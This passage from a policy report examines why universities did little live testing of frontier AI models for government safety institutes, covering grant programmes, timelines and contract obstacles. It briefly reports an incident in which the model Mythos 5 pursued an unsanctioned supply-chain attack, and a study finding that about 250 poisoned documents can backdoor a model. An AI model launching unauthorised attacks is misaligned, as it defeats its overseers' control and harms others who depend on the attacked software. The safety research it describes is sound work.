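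The first director of South Korea's institute was Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. He did not need to build a testing team from university staff on leave, because the institute's host is a large public laboratory that employs researchers full-time.

In France, Inria's researchers work alongside the national cybersecurity agency, the national measurement laboratory and a government team that specialises in digital regulation. This lets computer scientists work with people who handle secrets, and it required no new legal body. India spreads projects over several institutions, which makes it easier to use specialists in the country's many languages but harder to assemble a team at short notice.

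### What the joint tests show about these institutes

In November 2024 the institutes formed an international network. Its first ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to SIIA, an American trade association for software companies. They finished their first joint test before they met in San Francisco, according to a NIST fact sheet. The test used a version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1.

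The joint tests of July 2025 are better evidence because they involved agents. Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the part on hacking. Institutes from Canada, France, South Korea and other countries also took part. The institutes ran tasks from public benchmarks on open and closed models, and some ran the tests in their own languages.

Testing agents in several languages creates problems that university language researchers know well. Suppose an agent refuses a fraudulent request in English but carries out the Swahili version. Its safeguards may be weaker in Swahili, or the translator may have made the request sound innocent. A score of 0 or 1 can't distinguish between these explanations, so someone who knows Swahili has to read the agent's record.

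The joint tests show that an institute inside a university can lead agent evaluations, which were supposedly the hardest work for academics. But the participants mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests consistently, not to measure how dangerous the models were. They used public tasks and had no release date to meet, so the exercise does not show that a developer would trust a university-hosted institute with a secret model, or that the institute could finish testing one in a few days.

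### Why Britain did not use the Alan Turing Institute

Britain already had a national institute for AI when it created the Taskforce. The Alan Turing Institute opened in 2015 as the national institute for data science and added AI to its title in 2017. It is a charity founded by five universities and a public research funder. It had worked with GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence, so it had some experience of sensitive work.

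Critics of the Turing Institute thought it had missed the most important development in its field. In 2023 Martin Goodson, a former chair of the Royal Statistical Society's section on data science and AI, argued that it had failed to develop modern AI in Britain. He blamed the influence of universities, whose interests differed from those of industry and engineers. In June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that the Turing Institute had not kept the country at the forefront of AI, and proposed a new national laboratory. Ministers who agreed would have had little reason to give the Turing Institute urgent work on frontier models.

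In the institute's defence, the government had set it up to bring universities together and apply data science to many fields, including health, engineering and the environment, and had not given it the money to train large language models. In 2024 its main public funder promised it £100 million over five years, or £20 million a year. UK AISI has £66 million a year for a much narrower task, so the institute should not be expected to match it.

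Later work also supports the Turing Institute's side. In October 2025 its researchers, UK AISI and Anthropic published a study of data poisoning, an attack in which someone hides harmful examples in a model's training text. They found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a model, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion weights. People had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models harder to attack. The study suggests that the Institute's researchers could contribute to this kind of security research when they had suitable partners.

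Speed is a stronger argument for the ministers' decision, because Hogarth had only about five months before the summit. A new team could give all its time to frontier models, while the Turing Institute would have had to move people from other projects and satisfy its universities. Ministers could have put the Taskforce inside the institute with its own budget and director, but they would have had to negotiate that arrangement during the same five months.

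In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, urged the Turing Institute to concentrate on defence and security and to change its leadership. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her departure that September. Critics could take this to confirm that the institute had lacked direction, but Kyle's demand also implies that a body with university founders can do secret work if the government asks and pays for it.

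### University laboratories that do secret work

Three members of the American consortium already did such work. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology operates Lincoln Laboratory for the Defense Department. The Georgia Tech Research Institute and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory are two of the department's "university-affiliated research centers," which have long-term relationships with the department and maintain skills it considers essential.

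Lincoln Laboratory has a slightly different legal status, as a federally funded research and development centre. Federal rules give such centres more access to government and company information than an ordinary contractor has. In return, they must avoid conflicts of interest and not use their privileged position to compete with private companies. These conditions would address most of the objections to a consortium. A developer could share its model with a single organisation that did not sell a competing one, and the government could give that organisation's staff security clearances in advance.

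Universities have also run some of the most secret laboratories in the United States. The University of California managed Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, for more than 60 years. When the Commerce Department set up the TRAINS Taskforce in November 2024 to test AI for national security risks, its members included the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, whose staff know about nuclear and other weapons.

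A laboratory like this could have given the American institute security specialists, engineers and secure computers in 2023, but it would have had fewer language and benchmark researchers to offer. Staff at Lincoln Laboratory are mostly full-time employees who work away from the main campus, and many of their jobs require clearance, which would exclude the non-citizens in an ordinary research group. A government that used such a laboratory would get an employer with a university's name and long experience with secret work, but might still have to recruit people who knew how to evaluate language models.

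Britain's Heilbronn Institute for Mathematical Research, based mainly in Bristol, is a partnership between GCHQ and universities that lets academics continue their own research while doing government work. Its research fellows spend half their time on the institute's programme, which includes secret work, and half on research that they choose and can publish. A similar institute for AI evaluation could have let a benchmark specialist spend half of each week on government tests and the rest on her own papers. She would still have needed clearance, and colleagues to continue any test that ran past her half of the week.

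## Could grants and contracts have supplied the same capacity?

Grants could have paid for much of the preparation for government tests, such as designing new tasks and checking whether they measure the right thing. But they would have been too slow for testing unreleased models, because a grant takes months to arrange and run, while a developer may allow only days for testing. A standing contract with a university group might have been fast enough, though the government would still have needed its own experts to commission the tests and judge the results. UK AISI has funded a lot of university research, but none of its main programmes pays universities to test new models.

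### What UK AISI has funded

The simplest arrangement is a joint project. An academic submits a CV, a list of publications and a 500-word proposal, then refines the idea with the institute's researchers. AISI's *Academic Engagement* describes three such projects, with Sergey Levine at Berkeley on reducing deception by large models, with Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon on unlearning, and with Oxford researchers on a survey of unlearning. Projects usually last four to six months and produce something public, such as a joint paper, a data set or a competition. The institute decides case by case whether to provide money or computing power. It also invited proposals on agents, elicitation and the science of evaluation, so a benchmark specialist could have applied to help without leaving her university.

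According to AISI's *Blog*, the institute offered a bounty in November 2024 for new evaluations of dangerous capabilities and for agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools. This is the closest the institute has come to buying test tasks from the public.

The Systemic Safety Grants were larger. The UK government announced them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, in *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. The first phase was worth £4 million, the journalist Tom Quinn reported, with up to £200,000 for each project. Only British organisations could apply, though they could bring in foreign partners, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. More than 300 applied. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20.

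Seventeen of the 20 awards listed in AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* include at least one university. But AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) described the purpose as protecting "societal systems" that AI will affect, and most of the projects are only loosely related to testing frontier models. They cover subjects such as judges' use of AI agents, wearable devices and synthetic data for self-driving cars. Only two titles mention evaluation, and none names a model to be tested. The two are an Oxford project on agents that operate computers and a King's College London project on how groups of agents cooperate.

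The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with £5 million in total and up to £200,000 per project, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. That would cover 25 projects at the maximum award. Only academic institutions and non-profit organisations could apply, according to AISI's *Grants*, so this time companies could not compete. Applications closed on 1 August 2025. The official notice, which AISI (2025) last edited that October, lists no winners.

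The Alignment Project is by far the largest programme. In February 2026 AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 awards and total funding of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The average award would be £450,000 if all the money went to these 60 projects, but it may be lower, because the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the £27 million as "available" rather than spent.

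The Alignment Project supports some prominent academics, including two Stanford researchers who want to make model training more predictable, and economists at Yale and MIT who are applying the theory of incentives to AI. It also supports LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked applicants for "mitigations," meaning ways to prevent harm from misaligned systems, so the project was not a model-testing programme.

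| Programme | Money | Projects | University share | Mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint projects | Case by case | At least 3 | All three examples | Mitigations, new methods |
| Bounty | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | New test tasks, agent software |
| Systemic Safety Grants | £4 million in the first phase | 20 | 17 of 20 | New methods, studies of particular sectors |
| Challenge Fund | Up to £5 million | Unclear | Universities and non-profits only | New methods, mitigations |
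| Alignment Project | £27 million from several funders | 60 | Unclear, but includes Stanford, Yale and MIT | Mitigations |

None of these programmes is meant to produce finished tests of a named model. Some grant holders will run experiments on well-known models, but they will do so to answer their own research questions rather than to tell ministers whether a new release is dangerous. The institute does that work itself. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) credited the institute's technical team with testing more than 30 models.

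The institute funds a substantial amount of outside research. The three funds with published totals add up to £36 million, about a tenth of the £360 million that The New York Times reported as the government's backing for the institute, although companies, charities and other governments contributed part of the £27 million.

The pattern reflects what the institute chose to buy and is only weak evidence of what universities could have supplied. When the institute announced its first large grant programme, in May 2024, its own team was already testing models before release, so it had little reason to pay someone else for the same work. The programmes would be stronger evidence that universities couldn't do this work if the institute had asked them for live tests and received poor ones, but nothing public suggests that it asked.

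### American money for university evaluation

American agencies also funded university research on evaluation. In September 2024 NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon $6 million to set up a joint centre for testing and evaluating AI. The award was more than half of what the American safety institute received in a year, so NIST evidently thought a university was a good place to develop the science of measurement. But the centre was for research and experiment, and NIST kept the agreements for testing companies' unreleased models with its own institute.

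The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the computer science in American universities, started a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023. That autumn it announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, for research on how to design AI systems and show that they are safe. One of the foundation's partners was Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the AI safety community, so some of that community's money went to ordinary university departments through a public competition.

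AI companies have also paid for outside evaluation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with several philanthropic partners, and it has more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One of its aims is to make independent, standardised evaluations possible. A university group could use such a grant to build a test, but a government could not rely on such grants for a steady supply of testers, because the companies could stop paying and they have an interest in which risks the researchers study.

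### How long a grant takes

The UK government promised to announce the Challenge Fund's winners within 12 weeks. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended that projects funded directly by the institute last four to six months. A project on that schedule would produce results about seven to nine months after the application.

UK AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. A university group that applied for a grant on the day of the announcement would have finished its work between November 2026 and January 2027. By then, UK AISI had tested a newer version of the model, and Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.

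The official grant listing described a slower process than the press release did. AISI at first allowed up to 12 weeks for shortlisting alone, but a later timetable was much faster.

| Stage of the Challenge Fund | First timetable | Later timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | Up to 12 weeks | 2–4 weeks |
| Writing the full application | Depends on the project | About 2 weeks |
| Funding decision | Up to 12 weeks | Up to 4 weeks |
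| Start, after both sides sign | Up to 4 weeks | Up to 2 weeks |
| Total | Up to 28 weeks, plus writing | Up to about 12 weeks |

Neither total includes the time a university needs to review and sign the agreement.

The institute's two completed competitions took longer than planned. Applications for the Systemic Safety Grants closed on 26 November 2024, and the institute expected to confirm the winners by the end of January, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The institute announced them on 3 April, 18 weeks after the deadline. It planned to decide on Alignment Project applications within ten weeks of the September 2025 deadline but announced the winners after 23 weeks. The winners may have heard privately earlier, but if they did not, a four-to-six-month project would have ended eight to eleven months after the deadline.

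Hiring adds to the delay. One applicant to the Alignment Project complained that a start within two weeks of the decision left no time to recruit researchers. The institute replied that applicants could build recruitment into their timetable, which is reasonable for research but would delay a test further. If a university took three months to hire a postdoc, the seven to nine months would become ten to twelve.

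Comparing these months with the six days is slightly unfair to universities, because the institute had prepared in advance. A university group with the same preparation and access could have been as quick. Applying for a new grant whenever a company has a new model would therefore be too slow, but the government could still use university testers.

A standing contract would avoid the delay. The government would pay a group every year to keep a few people ready, and place an order when a model arrived. Under a similarly structured deal, CAISI can order benchmarks from Signature Science without holding a new competition each time. Live tests would also need the developer's permission, secure computers and cleared staff, but the parties could arrange all of these in advance.

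### Which work can wait

Building a test can usually wait. A university group could spend nine months on a simulated network or a set of chemistry questions, and the institute could then use it to test every later model. Checking an existing test for loopholes or wrong answers and measuring how long its tasks take people can also wait. Statistical methods stay useful the longest, because a better way to estimate a success rate from ten attempts still works when a company releases a new model.

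Test tasks go out of date. UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks went from impossible for any model to mostly solvable in about a year. If the institute had ordered a similarly difficult set at the start of that year and received it nine months later, it could have used the set for about three months before a model could solve most of it. Anyone who orders tests through grants has to guess how good models will be in a year and ask for harder tasks.

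Some studies of people can wait too. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured how AI persuades in general, so they would have been valuable whichever month they appeared. But an uplift study meant to help decide whether a particular model is safe to release has to finish before that decision.

The time-sensitive work begins when testers get access to a new model. They have to redo elicitation for that model, run the tests and read the records. Safeguard testing is especially hard to do from a distance. Xander Davies told The New York Times that after his team reports a weakness, the company tries to fix it and "report something back to us." The testers may then need to attack the repaired version, perhaps several times before the release, so a group that delivers one report at the end of a project would be of little use.

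It would therefore make sense for universities to do much of the building and checking, and for people who can respond within hours to run the live tests. Nearly all the institute's published joint work with academics fits this division, and that work could have started earlier. The Taskforce began in 2023 without a grant programme for evaluation methods. If it had announced one that July, on the same timetable as the later Challenge Fund, the first results would have arrived between February and April 2024, just as the institute was expanding its pre-deployment testing.

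### Why the government still needs its own experts

Buying research takes up the time of the people who would otherwise do it. The institute assigned each applicant it shortlisted for the Alignment Project a researcher, called a "research sponsor", who helped improve the method, budget and plan over about three or four weeks. If each of the 101 shortlisted proposals took two days of a sponsor's time, together they took 202 working days, or roughly a year of one person's work. Sponsors also read the initial applications, and reading 800 of them at 15 minutes each would take another 200 hours. Once the projects started, each was likely to need monthly calls and reports.

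A department without technical staff could not have judged the work it funded well. It might have paid for a hacking benchmark without noticing that the benchmark counted overwhelming the server as success, a fault that CAISI later found in CVE-Bench. It could have hired a second outside group to check the first, but if the two disagreed, it would still have needed someone who could tell which was right.

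The institute also needs experts to get lasting value from what it buys. Under DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement*, the standard contract for government-funded projects in the Alignment Project, the recipient owns what it produces, but the department gets a free and permanent licence to use it. The institute could therefore run a university's test on later models without paying again, but engineers would have to fit the test into the institute's software, keep it working and prevent the answers from leaking.

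The Taskforce's history is a partial counterexample. It signed up its first 11 partners when its team was very new, so an inexperienced customer can evidently get help from experienced suppliers. But the Taskforce was also hiring its own experts at the time. Amazon's use of a Carnegie Mellon chemistry group is not a counterexample, because Amazon had built the model and employed people who understood it.

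A government can manage with fewer experts than UK AISI employs, as CAISI does with help from other federal agencies. Outside suppliers can also do things that no government team could. UK AISI could hardly have employed the 2,000 people who attacked AI agents in the contest it ran with Gray Swan AI, but a few specialists could decide which attacks counted as successes and which weaknesses mattered.

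This supports contracting out part of the live testing as well as the preparation. It also rules out the simplest explanation for why universities were absent, that outsiders could never do sensitive work, since firms and non-profits were outsiders too.

### What kept universities out of testing contracts

No university appears to have said publicly that it turned down a contract to test models for UK AISI, and the institute may never have offered one. The Alignment Project's questions and answers are the best available evidence of what would have worried a university. They are about grants, but a contract would raise most of the same problems.

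A grant may be the wrong legal arrangement for ordering a test. The department's agreement requires the funded work to be research and non-commercial, and the recipient promises not to use the money for "economic activities". A university that studies how to evaluate agents easily meets these conditions, but one that tests a model to order, as a company would, looks more like a service supplier. For that work, the government would probably have had to use a procurement contract, which is subject to different rules.

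Overheads are a smaller problem than academics sometimes suggest. The Alignment Project pays all eligible costs, including a share of rent, administration and shared computing. If a university adds 50% to the direct cost of its research, a £200,000 grant leaves about £133,000 for the project. A university that normally charges more than the funder accepts has to cover the difference. A company also has overheads but can include them in its price.

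Payment terms may even favour universities. The department pays monthly for work already done. The recipient has two weeks to submit a claim, and the department has 30 days to pay once it approves one, so on a six-month grant of £200,000 the recipient could spend about £80,000 before the first payment arrived. A large university can probably cover that, but a small safety non-profit may struggle.

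Legal review is more serious, as the terms are typically not negotiable. The recipient must cover the department's losses from claims that arise out of the project, while the department limits its own liability to paying the grant. This risk is modest for a study of wearable devices but could be large for a live test. In October 2026 AISI announced the findings of its investigation into one of its own incidents, in which Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software or services that others depend on). A university's lawyers would want to know who would pay if the same thing happened on a campus computer.

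Staffing is probably the greatest obstacle. A doctoral student cannot lead an Alignment Project grant unless the university employs her, and the grant can fund only her work on the project, not a whole doctorate. She could help with a test for six months, but she would still need a thesis. A postdoc could work on testing full-time, but either side can end the grant agreement with 30 working days' notice, and the department won't pay the cost of ending the postdoc's employment. The grant does not cover training either, because the institute expects teams to have the necessary skills already. A language group that wanted to learn agent testing would have to fund its own training.

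A firm or research non-profit can move its salaried staff from one customer to the next. A university could employ research engineers in the same way, and some do, but it would need a contract of several years to justify the posts, and the institute's programmes have been short and hard to predict. In February 2026 the institute said applications for the Alignment Project's next round would open that summer. Later that year, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

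Limits on publication would have mattered less for grants than for live tests. The standard grant agreement lets recipients spend the money on publishing their results. It forbids them from disclosing the department's confidential information, and the Alignment Project decides any further limits case by case. An academic could publish a new method under these terms without much difficulty. A contract to test an unreleased model would probably have made most of the findings confidential, at least until the model's release. A company could accept that more easily than a postdoc looking for a lectureship.

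Academics can avoid several of these obstacles by starting a company. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon, including Kolter, founded Gray Swan AI, so some of the expertise UK AISI got from the firm came from a university. The Alignment Project also accepts university spin-offs. This route suits people who know how to attack models, because AI companies will also pay for that skill. It would be harder for a specialist in construct validity, because few customers besides the government may pay to learn that a popular test measures the wrong thing.
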